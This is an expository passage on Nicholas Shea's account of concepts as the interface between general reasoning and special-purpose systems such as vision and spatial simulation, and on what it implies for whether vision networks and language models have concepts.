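Nicholas Shea's *Concepts at the Interface* (2024) argues that concepts connect general reasoning with special-purpose systems, such as those for vision, space, movement and value. We can combine concepts freely in deliberate thought, and we can also use them to simulate a situation in a special-purpose system and then reason from the result. For example, to work out whether a bed will go through a door, you can think about the question in general terms, then imagine turning the bed on its side, notice that the headboard catches, and conclude that you have to take the bed apart.

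The scene network's bed unit belongs to something like a special-purpose vision system, with no general reasoning to connect to. On this view, the network could have an excellent visual category of beds and still lack a concept, because only the system that produced the category can use it. Systems that combine vision with language are a less clear case. They can describe a bed, compare it with a door and reason in words about whether it will fit through, but that doesn't show that they can simulate turning the bed to get it through.

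In a discussion of Shea's book, Sarah Fisher noted that language models seem to lack a spatial map and representations of movement. In his reply in *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, Shea treats "concept" as a theoretical term with more than one possible definition. A narrow definition might require only general-purpose combination, which would include young children, some computer systems and perhaps some animals. A wide one might add working memory, control of attention, monitoring of one's own thinking and the ability to connect to special-purpose systems. Shea doesn't insist on the wide definition, but he points out that a system with concepts only in the narrow sense would lack the powerful kinds of inference the other abilities allow.

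Shea can therefore say that chatbots think differently from people without denying that they have concepts. He also leaves open how many special-purpose representations current systems already have. If a language model has learned from text which colours are similar, it may have a special-purpose representation of colour that it could use to run simulations. Systems could acquire more such representations from pictures, video and controlling a robot. People also combine these representations into one model of a situation, which includes the bed, the door and the stairs. Shea thinks this ability might be "just around the computational corner", or far beyond what current systems can do.
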